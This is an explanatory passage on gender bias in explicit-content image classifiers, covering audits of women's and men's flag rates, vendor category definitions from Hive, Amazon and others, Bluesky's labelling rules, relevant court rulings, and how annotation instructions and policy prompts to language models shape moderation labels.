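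Leu and colleagues concluded that women's faces were a stronger signal for these classifiers than men's bare torsos. The maps make this plausible, especially for CLIP-classifier, but they are selected examples, and the auditors did not report how often each region ranked highest. Most of the flagged pictures showed women, so most of the faces in the maps would be women's even if the model reacted to any face. A stricter test would swap a man's face for a woman's in the same picture and compare the scores. If women's faces do raise the score, they are a proxy cue, most likely learned from the mix of pictures in the training set.

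### Comparing women and men at equal exposure

The skin-exposure ratio in *Bias at the End of the Score* offers a way to find out how much of the gap would remain if the women and men in a collection were equally undressed, which heat maps cannot show. The ratio is the share of the visible person that is bare skin below the face. The numerator excludes facial skin because a close-up portrait would otherwise count as highly exposed.

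An auditor would compute the ratio for every picture, sort the pictures into bands of similar exposure, and compare the flag rates for pictures of women and men within each band. The following invented example has two classifiers, A and B, and 1,000 harmless pictures of each gender.

| Exposed skin | Women's pictures | Men's pictures | A flags, women | A flags, men | B flags, women | B flags, men |
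|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 600 | 900 | 6 | 9 | 24 | 18 |
| 20–40% | 300 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 36 | 5 |
| Over 40% | 100 | 20 | 40 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76 | 25 | 76 | 25 |

Both classifiers flag 7.6% of the women's pictures and 2.5% of the men's. Classifier A flags 1%, 10% and 40% of the pictures in the three bands, whatever the gender, so its entire gap comes from the fact that the women in this collection show more skin. Classifier B flags women more often in every band. To summarise the difference in one number, the auditor can average the gaps within the bands,

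D = Σ_b w_b (f_W,b − f_M,b),

where f_W,b and f_M,b are the flag rates for women and men in band b, and w_b is the share of all pictures that fall in that band. For A, D is zero. For B it is about 3 percentage points, so more than half of the original gap of 5.1 points remains at equal exposure.

The developer of A has to decide whether the category definition should give bare skin so much weight, while the developer of B has to find out what besides bare skin raises the score of women's pictures.

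Two pictures with equal exposure can still differ, because the ratio ignores pose and counts a square centimetre of forearm the same as one of cleavage. It also depends on the software that separates skin from clothing, which may make more mistakes on some skin tones or fabrics. Mauro's photographs with a bra show that a garment can raise a score without any more bare skin, so an auditor should also compare pictures by type of clothing. The bands with the most exposure will often contain few men, as in the example, so estimates for those bands will be unreliable.

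Comparing only nude images partly controls for differences in clothing. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of three classifiers wrongly flagged artworks showing women significantly more often than those showing men.

### What a filter does to a collection

When men already outnumber women in a collection, filtering it with such a classifier widens the imbalance, and the audit's rates make it possible to calculate by how much. If a collection has r pictures of men for every picture of a woman, and the filter removes a share f_M of the men's pictures and f_W of the women's, the new ratio is

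r × (1 − f_M) / (1 − f_W).

The audit covers 7,069 GCC pictures of men and 4,037 of women, a ratio of men to women of 1.75. CLIP-classifier would remove about 47 of the pictures of men and 748 of those of women, raising the ratio to 2.14 and lowering women's share from 36% to 32%. NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance would raise the ratio only to 1.77 and 1.78. On MSCOCO, CLIP-classifier would raise it from 2.22 to 2.32.

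Developers sometimes filter with LAION's classifier more strictly than the audit did. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company filtered part of LAION-5B for that image generator at a threshold of 0.1. The audit did not test this threshold, so its effect on the ratio of men to women is unknown.

OpenAI trained classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, and set the thresholds to catch as many as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, although most of the removed pictures broke no rule. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compared the captions before and after filtering and found that the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and the word "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "man" to "woman" rose by about 9%. The effect on what a model generated could be much larger. When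 asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

OpenAI suggested that the original pictures may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers may have been biased by how they were implemented or how their classes were defined. Caption counts cannot distinguish between these possible causes, and they also include the effect of the violence filter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

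### Detectors as measuring instruments

Researchers who study how image generators sexualise women often need to score thousands of pictures, and tend to use an NSFW detector to do it. If the detector is itself more likely to flag women, some of the bias they attribute to the generator comes from the detector.

For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), researchers generated 26,400 pictures of men and women with two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that a detector flagged the women's pictures more often. The detector was the model that Leu and colleagues call NSFW-CNN, which had flagged harmless photographs of women in GCC about six times as often as those of men. The rates are not directly comparable, because the 2026 study counted "sexy" and "hentai" as well as "porn" and applied the model to synthetic images.

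A detector's flag rate F for a group depends on the true share e of explicit pictures, the share T of those that the detector catches, and its false positive rate P.

F = eT + (1 − e)P, so that e = (F − P) / (T − P).

Suppose a detector flags 12% of a generator's pictures of women and 4% of its pictures of men. If its false positive rates are 10% for women and 2% for men, and it catches 90% of the explicit pictures of both, then 2.5% of the pictures of women and 2.3% of the pictures of men are actually explicit. The detector would flag pictures of women three times as often, even though the generator made explicit pictures of women and men at almost the same rate. To correct for this, a study needs the false positive and true positive rates for each gender, measured on pictures like its own. Leu and colleagues' audit gives only the false positive rates, and only for photographs.

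The 2026 study's case against the generators rests on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures as well as on the detector. They saw bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often in pictures of women. That observation does not depend on NSFW-CNN, but they gave no counts for it. In *Large image datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu likewise used a detector's scores to choose which ImageNet categories to search, then inspected the pictures by hand. Inspection guards against false alarms in the categories they searched, but it cannot find objectionable pictures in categories that the detector scored low.

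A second measure with different weaknesses gives better protection against a detector's bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* studied software that adjusts generated pictures to raise their scores from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The share of pictures that a detector flagged rose 2.7 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects (19 percentage points against 7). Exposed skin, which the researchers measured without the detector or any labels for sexual content, rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects. A detector's bias therefore cannot explain the skin result.

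Human raters are another alternative. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people who rated generated images tended to find women from neutrally worded prompts less sexualised than other subjects, including men from positively or negatively worded prompts. These results do not contradict those of the 2026 study, which used different prompts and images. Raters have biases of their own, but researchers who use only a detector cannot know whether people would agree with it.

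Circularity can also arise when one company's detector supplies the labels for another's. OpenAI built a classifier to stop DALL·E 3 from showing racy pictures. It first labelled training images by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt as unsafe, but flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures. To clean up the labels, OpenAI used Microsoft's "racy" score, the same score on which the Guardian's two underwear photographs differed by 82 percentage points. Staff checked 1,024 images by hand to choose a cut-off, which the company then used to relabel the dataset.

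The cleaning improved the classifier on OpenAI's own tests. On one test set, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, while the share of racy pictures it caught barely changed. But the published error rates are not broken down by gender, so they don't show whether the new classifier inherited a gender gap from Microsoft's.

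## Defining the category: what counts as nudity or as suggestive

Auditors count a classifier's errors by comparing its output with reference labels, which annotators can't assign until someone defines the category. Companies that sell classifiers publish definitions so that customers know what a high score means. These definitions may leave out much of the instruction annotators receive, but several already require a classifier to treat women and men differently.

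### Where the definitions name gender

Hive, which sells moderation classifiers to online platforms, publishes unusually detailed definitions. Its image model has many "heads", each of which answers one question about a picture, such as whether it contains a sex toy. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the broadest head for sexual content classifies pictures as explicit, suggestive or neither. A picture is explicit if it shows a female nipple, genitals, bare buttocks or a sex act. A shirtless man makes a picture only suggestive, as do breasts without visible nipples and people wearing only underwear or swimwear.

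Many of the narrower heads also depend on gender. One flags female breasts with a visible nipple or areola and excludes male breasts, while another flags shirtless men. The cleavage head applies only to women, and the bulge head applies only to penises visible under clothing. Hive has a head for women's swimwear but none for men's. It suggests that platforms allowing swimwear could let through pictures that score above 0.9 for both suggestive content and female swimwear. To do the same for men in swimming trunks, a platform would have to exempt shirtless men in general.

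Amazon makes the same distinction between women's and men's nipples. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* maps the labels in version 6.1 of the image model to those in version 7, which replaced it in 2024. The older version put "Barechested Male" under "Suggestive" and a woman's exposed nipple under "Explicit Nudity". Version 7 puts "Exposed Female Nipple" under "Explicit" and "Exposed Male Nipple" under "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing". A customer who blocks only the "Explicit" heading therefore removes images of topless women but keeps those of topless men. For swimwear and underwear, Amazon puts matching labels for men and women under a single heading.

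Meta says it restricts nudity because some people "may be sensitive to this type of content", particularly because of their cultural background or age. Its rule on female nipples has exceptions for protests, breastfeeding and mastectomy scars, sometimes with a warning screen. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised the distinction between male and female bodies in a 2023 decision on nudity and gender identity.

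Meta makes these allowances where the purpose of the picture is clear, so a person or a program has to work out why a woman's breast is visible. Hive's definitions contain no exception for breastfeeding, so a platform that relies on Hive's scores but wants to follow Meta's policy needs another way to find breastfeeding pictures.

A classifier that applies a rule about female nipples also has to determine whether a chest is female. When the chest is ambiguous, the face is useful evidence. This makes it harder to interpret the heat maps that show Leu and colleagues' classifiers responding to women's faces. If the training labels follow such a rule, the face helps a model predict the label when a chest is bare, but not when the woman is fully dressed. An auditor who wants to show that the face is a proxy cue should therefore test images of dressed people.

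### Rules that leave gender out

Google Cloud defines both "racy" and "adult" content without mentioning gender. Its examples of racy content are "skimpy or sheer clothing", "strategically covered nudity", "lewd or provocative poses" and close-ups of "sensitive body areas", and it notes that the list is incomplete. Its adult category covers content such as nudity, pornography and sexual activities. Microsoft defines "racy" pictures as sexually suggestive, and both companies' definitions of the term leave annotators to decide which images qualify.

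Most of Google's terms require annotators to use their judgment. Suppose an annotator sees one picture of a man and another of a woman, both lying on their sides on a beach, and finds the woman's pose provocative and the man's relaxed. The annotator would then label the two pictures differently without breaking any rule.

The phrase "strategically covered nudity" can also implicitly bring back the distinction between women's and men's nipples. Arms crossed over the chest cover something that convention requires a topless woman, but not a bare-chested man, to cover. Google Cloud has said that its classifier recognises most swimsuit and lingerie photographs as non-pornographic because it detects that the "strategic" parts are covered. The company did not list those parts, but for a woman in a bikini they presumably include the breasts.

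Other definitions need little judgment but still apply mostly to women. Hive defines a miniskirt as a skirt that ends above the middle of the thigh and is not joined to the top by the same fabric. An annotator can check both conditions by looking at the picture. The rule applies "regardless of gender", but nearly all the pictures that meet it will show women. Hive's definition of a negligee also covers wearers of any gender. A platform that hides either garment will hide far more pictures of women than of men, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

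An auditor can partly tell these kinds of rule apart by comparing different measurements. The table shows what to expect from a classifier that perfectly reproduces its definition or its annotators' judgments.

| Kind of rule | Example | Man and woman in the same clothes and pose | Flag rates in a mixed collection | False positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different for men and women in words | Visible female nipple | Different results | Usually higher for women | Zero for both |
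| Neutral in words, but dependent on judgment | Provocative pose | Different if annotators judge the two differently | Depends on the annotators | Depends on who supplies the reference labels |
| Neutral in words, but more often met by one group | Miniskirt | Same result | Higher for women | Zero for both |

A matched-pair test would detect the nipple rule but not the miniskirt rule. Comparing false positive rates would detect neither, because a flag that follows either rule counts as correct. A vendor could therefore truthfully report equal error rates for a classifier that blocks topless women and allows topless men.

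Definitions in use often mix description with judgment. Annotators have to judge what counts as "skimpy clothing", but shops also sell more revealing clothes to women, so the label's effect on women could come from the annotators, the clothes or both. Amazon's newer labels rely less on annotators' judgment because they describe what is visible. In version 7, AWS replaced the heading "Suggestive" with headings for non-explicit nudity, kissing, and swimwear or underwear, and mapped "Revealing Clothes" to "Obstructed Intimate Parts". Annotators still have to know which parts count as intimate, and whether Amazon counts nipples depends on the person's gender.

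### How Bluesky turns scores into labels

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, is one of the few platforms where outsiders can trace every step from a published definition to the treatment of a post. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) explain that the network sends images to Hive, which returns 128 scores from 54 heads. A program called Automod then compares only 16 of those scores, each with a fixed threshold.

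Bluesky published the code in April 2024, but its *hepa (indigo edition)* describes the version in use as a similar, private one. The public rules still seem to be a good approximation. Singh and colleagues ran them on 336 single-image posts that Bluesky's system had labelled, and the rules flagged 311 (92.6%).

Automod checks for "porn" first, then "sexual" content, then "nudity". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* lists which Hive classes trigger each label.

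- "Porn" applies to sexual activity, with a threshold of 0.90, and to realistic nudity. It also applies to some less common cases, such as sexual contact between people and animals.
- "Sexual" applies to sexual intent, which includes sex acts that someone has blurred or cropped out. It also applies to sex toys and to people in male or female underwear, with a threshold of 0.98 for underwear.
- "Nudity" applies to male nudity, female nudity and people who are undressed even if their pose hides their genitals or nipples.

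By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled "porn" from users' feeds, puts a warning on those labelled "sexual" and shows those labelled "nudity". According to the documentation for AT Protocol, the system Bluesky runs on, only adults who have enabled adult content can click through a warning on "porn" or "sexual" images, while "nudity" has no such age restriction.

People rarely review these decisions before they take effect. Singh and colleagues collected 7.4 million "porn" labels, 2.2 million "sexual" labels and 271,000 "nudity" labels from 2025. Half of the "sexual" labels appeared within 6.2 seconds of the post. A public copy of Bluesky's code contains one exception. If the profile of an account less than two days old seems "sexual", the program reports it instead of labelling it.

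The next table shows how the published rules apply to several photographs, assuming that Hive scores each one exactly as its definitions require and that nothing else in the picture is sexual.

| Photograph | Main Hive classes | Automod's label | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirtless man in gym shorts | Shirtless male, suggestive | None | Shown |
| Topless woman, nipples visible | Female nudity, explicit, realistic nudity | Probably "porn" | Hidden |
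| Man in boxer shorts | Male underwear, suggestive | "Sexual" | Warning |
| Woman in a bra and knickers | Female underwear, suggestive | "Sexual" | Warning |
| Woman in a sports bra and leggings | Female underwear, sports bra | "Sexual" | Warning |
| Woman in a bikini | Female swimwear, suggestive | None | Shown |

The shirtless man passes because Automod does not use Hive's "shirtless male" or "suggestive" scores, however high they are. It does not use the "cleavage" score either, so some revealing pictures of women also pass. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, and judged 36 of them to be unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed. Seven of the 36 had high scores for cleavage and two for a shirtless man.

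Automod labels the topless woman "porn" because it checks for realistic nudity before female nudity, which alone would lead to the "nudity" label. Hive refers readers to its broad explicit class to define realistic nudity, and that class includes visible female nipples. Hive also says the realistic class excludes topless women whose nipples are fully covered, which implies that it includes those whose nipples are uncovered. If so, the "nudity" label applies mainly to art, which the realistic class also excludes. Bluesky's description of that label gives artistic nudes as its example.

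People can easily read the same rules differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* used a language model to turn the rules and Hive's definitions into a written policy for its benchmark of Bluesky posts. That policy classifies visible female nipples as non-sexual nudity, although the program would probably label a photograph of them "porn".

### One threshold, two definitions of underwear

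Bluesky uses a threshold of 0.98 for both men's and women's underwear, but Hive defines the two categories differently. It counts women's underwear that shows above the waist of their trousers. It does not count boxer shorts that show only above the waistline, unless the man wears his trousers so low that most of the underwear is visible. Hive's model also scores the two categories with separate heads, so 0.98 may be harder to reach on one than on the other.

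Sports bras make a larger difference. Hive counts them as female underwear if the woman wears nothing over them. Yet it has a separate classifier head for sports bras and similar garments, which it describes as not generally considered underwear and acceptable in public without another layer. Automod uses the underwear score and ignores the sports-bra score.

Hive defines a sports bra as underwear, and a rule treats underwear as sexual, so a woman's picture of herself lifting weights in a sports bra could be labelled "sexual". This could happen even if nobody found her pose provocative and the model did not associate women's faces with pornography. A bare-chested man's picture of himself lifting weights would receive no label, and neither would a picture of a woman in a bikini, which covers about as much as a sports bra.

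These are predictions from the documents, and Hive's classifier may actually score sports bras well below 0.98. The high threshold makes the rule cautious. Among the unsafe posts that Bluesky missed, Singh and colleagues found near-misses whose scores on the underwear heads were typically 0.07 or 0.08 below the threshold. They also judged 85.6% of a sample of 111 posts labelled "sexual" to be unsafe, but that figure combines men and women. An auditor could settle this by sending Hive a few hundred gym photographs each of men and women and comparing the scores with Automod's thresholds.

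Hive says it used a workforce of more than five million contributors to label millions of training images for a set of newer classes. If its annotators received the published definition of female underwear, more careful labelling would make the problem worse, because the classifier would more reliably treat a sports bra as underwear.

Precise wording can prevent other errors. Hive's definitions for its two bra classes both exclude bras that nobody is wearing, such as one on a hanger or on the floor. Under either definition, flagging the picture of Mauro bare-chested with a bra beside him would be a clear false positive. Microsoft's tool scored that picture at 99% for raciness, and Microsoft could have defended the score under a definition that says only "sexually suggestive".

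### Statutes and court rulings

American lawmakers distinguished between men's and women's nipples long before explicit-content classifiers existed. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law against selling sexual material to minors. The law defined nudity as uncovered genitals, pubic areas or buttocks of either sex, or a female breast without an opaque covering below the top of the nipple. It also included covered but visibly aroused male genitals, a category similar to Hive's separate class for bulges.

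Newer laws make the same distinction. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. Its definition of an intimate image covers the uncovered nipple of a female past puberty, but not a male nipple. The Act gives platforms a legal reason to recognise female nipples, but does not oblige them to hide a picture that a woman chooses to post of herself.

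American courts disagree about whether governments may punish women for going topless where men may do so. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection requires a law that treats the sexes differently to serve an important public aim and be substantially related to it. In *Free the Nipple v. Fort Collins* (2019), campaigners challenged a Colorado city's ban on women baring their breasts in public. The city argued that the ban protected children, public order and traffic safety. A federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order against the ban by two votes to one. The majority thought the campaigners would probably win and that the ban reflected a stereotype of women's breasts as sexual objects.

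That same month, New Hampshire's highest court voted three to two to uphold a similar ordinance in *State v. Lilley*. The majority reasoned that the ordinance banned public nudity for everyone, even though it defined nudity differently for women. In *Eline v. Ocean City* (2021), another federal appeals court upheld a Maryland resort town's ban and accepted protecting public sensibilities as an important aim.

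Many people see women's breasts as sexual, and the Ocean City court treated this as a reason to allow the ban. The Fort Collins majority considered that view a stereotype, which a government should not enforce just because it is widespread. Meta's appeal to its users' sensitivities resembles the Ocean City argument.

None of these rulings requires a platform to change its rules, because equal protection restrains governments, not private companies. The laws also don't explain why a platform applies the same rule in places that allow women to go topless. New York's highest court cleared a group of women who had bared their breasts in a Rochester park in *People v. Santorelli* (1992), and an Ontario court acquitted a woman who had walked topless through Guelph in *R. v. Jacob* (1996).

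### App stores and advertisers

Platforms also depend on the companies that distribute their apps and buy their advertising. Apple's App Store guidelines prohibit overtly sexual or pornographic material. Google Play's policy prohibits sexual poses in clothing that would be unacceptable in public, a standard that again depends on local custom. Neither rule explicitly treats women's nipples differently from men's, but a company that fears its app will be removed has a reason to be stricter than the wording requires. Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom said in 2015 that the platform's ban on female nipples was connected to Apple's age ratings.

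The evidence from Tumblr, a blogging platform, is more ambiguous. Apple removed Tumblr's app from the App Store in November 2018 after child sexual abuse images got past the platform's filters. The following month, Tumblr announced a ban on adult content, which it defined to include "female-presenting nipples". The timing suggests that Apple's decision contributed to the ban, but Apple had removed the app over illegal images and had not asked for a rule specifically about adult women's nipples.

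Advertisers' standards have a similar effect. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group that closed in 2024, advised its members not to advertise beside explicit sex or displays of genitals, and treated extensive nudity as high risk. Its wording did not single out women, but a platform that wants to reassure advertisers may apply the strictest common definition of nudity, which includes the female nipple.

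For Hive and Amazon, commercial pressure is only a plausible explanation, since neither company gives a reason for the distinction in its definitions. Both sell to many platforms, and a class that matches most customers' policies is easier to sell. Hive tells customers to decide which classes matter to them. A platform that wanted to allow topless women could ignore the broad explicit class and block pictures that score high on Hive's separate heads for genitals, buttocks and sexual activity.

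## Writing instructions for the people and models that label

However a company defines a category, the wording of the instructions it gives annotators determines how much of each decision is their own.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to set up labelling. In prescriptive annotation, the developer writes one standard and asks annotators to apply it even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgments, and the developer treats differences between their answers as information.

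If the person who writes the instructions thinks that a sports bra is suggestive and a man's bare chest is not, prescriptive annotation puts that view into every label, including those from annotators who disagree. Descriptive annotation records the views of the annotators the developer hired, so a team in another country might label the same pictures differently. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in eight countries differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language is.

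A researcher who wants to know what people find suggestive needs descriptive labels, while a platform that has to enforce one policy needs prescriptive ones. Many developers choose neither and give annotators only a short definition. Röttger and colleagues compared these three approaches by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

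| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The formula for kappa is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. The opinion group's figures imply a P_e of about 0.67, so its 73.9% is not much better than chance.

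The annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The definition seems to have had little effect. Images may work differently from text, but if they don't, annotators who receive only the phrase "sexually suggestive" will apply their own norms while the developer believes they are applying a rule.

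If guidelines called every sports bra suggestive, annotators would agree almost perfectly, but that would not make the rule fair. The advantage of prescriptive annotation is that the rule is written down, so people can read it and object to it. But it is laborious, and no guidelines cover every case. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Explicit instructions do not remove all personal bias either. In earlier research on hate speech, targeted prompts reduced annotators' racial bias but did not eliminate it.

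Even with good guidelines, developers usually cannot tell which rule led to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline they applied to each item as well as the class they chose. If images of women were labelled "racy" more often than images of men, these records would make the gap much easier to trace. If annotators cited "provocative pose" for 8% of the women in a set of gym photographs and 1% of the men, the developer would know which rule to examine first.

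### Six pictures under three instructions

The table below is an illustration, not a test result. It shows how three instructions would apply to six imagined photographs, none of which depicts a sexual act.

- **Opinion:** "Is this picture sexual?"
- **Body parts:** "Label the picture if it shows genitals, bare buttocks, or a female nipple or areola."
- **Acts or intent:** "Label the picture if it shows a sexual act, or if someone clearly made it to arouse viewers."

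| Photograph | Opinion | Body parts | Acts or intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman lifting weights in a sports bra and leggings | Depends on the annotator | No | No |
| Man lifting weights in a vest and shorts | Probably no | No | No |
| Woman breastfeeding, areola partly visible | Depends on the annotator | Yes | No |
| Pregnant woman with her belly bare and her breasts covered | Depends on the annotator | No | No |
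| Shirtless man on a beach | Probably no | No | No |
| Topless woman on a beach, in the same pose | Depends on the annotator | Yes | No, unless the annotator infers intent |

The opinion question doesn't settle how to label four of the six pictures, and all four show women. Two careful annotators could label them in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

Annotators can decide every case from the body-part list, and its wording shows where it treats women and men differently. Deleting "female" would lead them to label the shirtless man as well as the topless woman, while deleting nipples and areolas would leave all six pictures unlabelled. The list treats the breastfeeding mother and the topless sunbather alike because it covers nudity regardless of purpose. An exception for breastfeeding would change only the third picture's label.

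The rule about acts or intent comes closest to separating sexual pictures from the rest, but annotators can't see intent. They have to infer it from the pose, the expression and the setting, and they may do so differently for women and men. Hive's class for sexual intent has this problem. It includes people in "sexual positions or poses" even without nudity, but excludes "suggestive poses" if the original picture contained no nudity. It also excludes exposed chests, arms and legs if the picture did not come from pornography. An annotator who sees only the picture often can't tell where it came from.

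Microsoft also relies mainly on behaviour and purpose in its newer moderation product. For sexual images, the lowest level above "safe" covers "sexually suggestive behaviors or acts", and the next includes scenes meant to be arousing. Under this wording, it would be hard to defend flagging the photograph of Mauro with the bra beside him.

A developer can combine the last two instructions by asking annotators to answer both questions about each picture. They would then mark the breastfeeding photograph as containing nudity but not as sexual. A platform could treat nudity and sexual content differently without relabelling anything.

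A list of body parts is still only as neutral as the choice of parts. In *ICM-Assistant*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divided rules for "sexy" pictures into exposed body parts, actions such as taking off clothes, and where the camera focuses. They wrote four versions of the rules, covering viewers over and under 13 in open and conservative cultures. A picture of a seated woman with bare legs counted as sexy under both conservative versions but neither open one. Each version can be applied consistently, so consistency does not help in choosing between them.

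Their method also shows how cues about gender can return even after a rule has been made precise. One rule disallows bare lower legs. To produce training material, the researchers told a vision-language model that a picture was sexy because the person was "naked from thighs to ankles", and asked it to explain why. The explanation included the woman's exposed legs and also her painted toenails, which the rule does not cover. A model trained on many such explanations could learn to associate nail varnish with the label.

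### Whose judgment the labels record

Annotators at companies that label images for paying clients may try to give the client's answer instead of answering the question they are asked. The distinction between rules and opinions doesn't account for this. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied the problem in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) through fieldwork at labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

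In one project in Sofia, a client emailed categories for labelling faces. Annotators had to mark each person as male or female, choose an age group and pick one of seven ethnicities. They told the researchers that this was easy, and the project manager could not remember anyone asking him about it. When staff were unsure about a label, they asked the client. A reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. When the researchers asked people at several companies what "quality" meant, the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

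The Buenos Aires team once had to classify vehicles at a petrol station without any categories from the client. A quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. If a developer sent such a company photographs with the question "Is it sexual?", the labels might record the annotators' guess at what the developer wanted, rather than the annotators' own norms or the developer's.

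Margaret Mitchell suggested that the commercial detectors learned their view of women from straight male annotators. Annotators' views may matter less than this implies, since these findings show that a client's categories and corrections can override what annotators think, whoever they are. But the projects that Miceli and colleagues describe in detail concerned vehicles and faces, where clients usually gave clear instructions. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that personal views matter more when the instructions are vague, as they may have been for "racy".

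### Giving people and models the same policy

Developers can now give a written policy to a vision-language model as well as to people. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models and people on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. The set has four equal parts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, which were expected to be harmless.

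Two of the researchers labelled the posts themselves, starting with a pilot of 100 posts and using Bluesky's official definitions. They discussed every disagreement and turned their decisions into a codebook, with explicit rules for difficult cases such as artistic nudity. Both then labelled the full set independently, and a third researcher settled the disagreements they could not resolve. In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. The two researchers continued to revise theirs after labelling the random posts.

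The two labellers' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, but this figure combines easy and difficult posts. They agreed on all 1,000 posts from the verified organisations. In the random sample they initially disagreed on 31 posts, more than the 27 or so they finally judged unsafe. Among the posts that Bluesky had labelled, they disagreed on 163. If all 163 disagreements were about whether a post was safe, kappa for that group was only about 0.4, because 84% of its posts were unsafe and two people would often agree by chance. Most of the disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, so agreement on sexual content was probably better.

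The researchers gave the models Bluesky's policy in different amounts of detail. The shortest version was 242 words and contained only the names and brief descriptions of the labels. Longer versions added 1,574 words on the reasons for moderation, 1,198 words of detailed rules, or both. With only the short descriptions, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the human annotators had. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates.

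It also made the decisions more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model catches. Detailed rules raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached 0.60 on the random posts, and Bluesky's own system reached 0.22. Since the sample contained so few unsafe posts, a handful of different decisions would change these scores noticeably.

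Instructions have much less effect on a model that has already learned another set of rules. Meta trained Llama Guard, a version of its Llama 4 model, to detect unsafe content according to Meta's own categories. The researchers replaced those categories with Bluesky's policy and compared the results with ordinary Llama 4's.

| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | F1 on random posts | Harmless posts flagged |
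|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, own categories | 11.5% | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 0.44 | 2.0% |

The new policy removed more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on harmless posts, so it is more accurate to call the model hard to steer than to say it lacks steerability, as the researchers concluded. A developer who rewrites a biased category definition would have to test whether such a model follows the new wording. Some newer models are built to take a policy as input.

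#### Different readings of the same rules

Two general-purpose models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed when given the same full policy. Where they differed on adult content, Qwen often labelled posts "porn" that Gemma labelled "sexual". Bluesky hides posts with the first label and puts a warning on posts with the second. Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the models differed and preferred Gemma's label in 89% of them.

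When the researchers asked the models to quote the rules behind their decisions, each model quoted only about half of the policy's 177 rules. The models quoted similar rules when they agreed and different ones when they disagreed. They quoted the rules after deciding, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes. For the same reason, a human annotator's record of which guideline applied is only partial evidence of why they chose a label.

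Examples can change what a label covers even if its definition stays the same. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the short label descriptions and ten past decisions for each label. When the examples were typical of their label, ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of the random posts on average. When the examples were the ones most similar to the post under review, the rate rose to 28.7%. One model's false "sexual" labels increased from 30 to 176. Human annotators may react differently to the examples in their instructions.

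#### What the benchmark implies about women and men

The researchers did not measure whether the models treated women and men differently, and they leave systematic bias to future research, so any conclusion about a gender gap is an inference. The halved flagging rate also covers every kind of unsafe content, including insults and threats, so the change for sexual images alone may have been larger or smaller.

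Detailed rules could lead a model to flag fewer harmless pictures without narrowing the gap between women and men. Suppose a model flags 10% of harmless pictures of women and 6% of those of men when given short descriptions, but 6% and 2% when given detailed rules. In a collection with equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls from 8% to 4%. The gap remains four percentage points, and women's pictures go from 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men's to three times as likely.

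The detailed rules, which derive from Hive's definitions, count a sports bra with nothing over it as "sexual" but not a man's bare chest. A model that followed them more closely would therefore label more photographs of women at the gym as sexual.

The rules also list visible female nipples under both "porn" and "nudity". The model has to choose one label, so it must judge whether a photograph of a topless woman is sexual. The rules are detailed and run to more than a thousand words, but they leave open much the same question as the shortest instruction in the six-picture example.

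### What vendors disclose about their labelling

Miceli and colleagues recommend that clients record the instructions they gave annotators and how they resolved ambiguous cases. They also want the documentation to show whose categories the annotators applied and who decided whether a label was correct. Companies that sell explicit-content classifiers publish little of this information.

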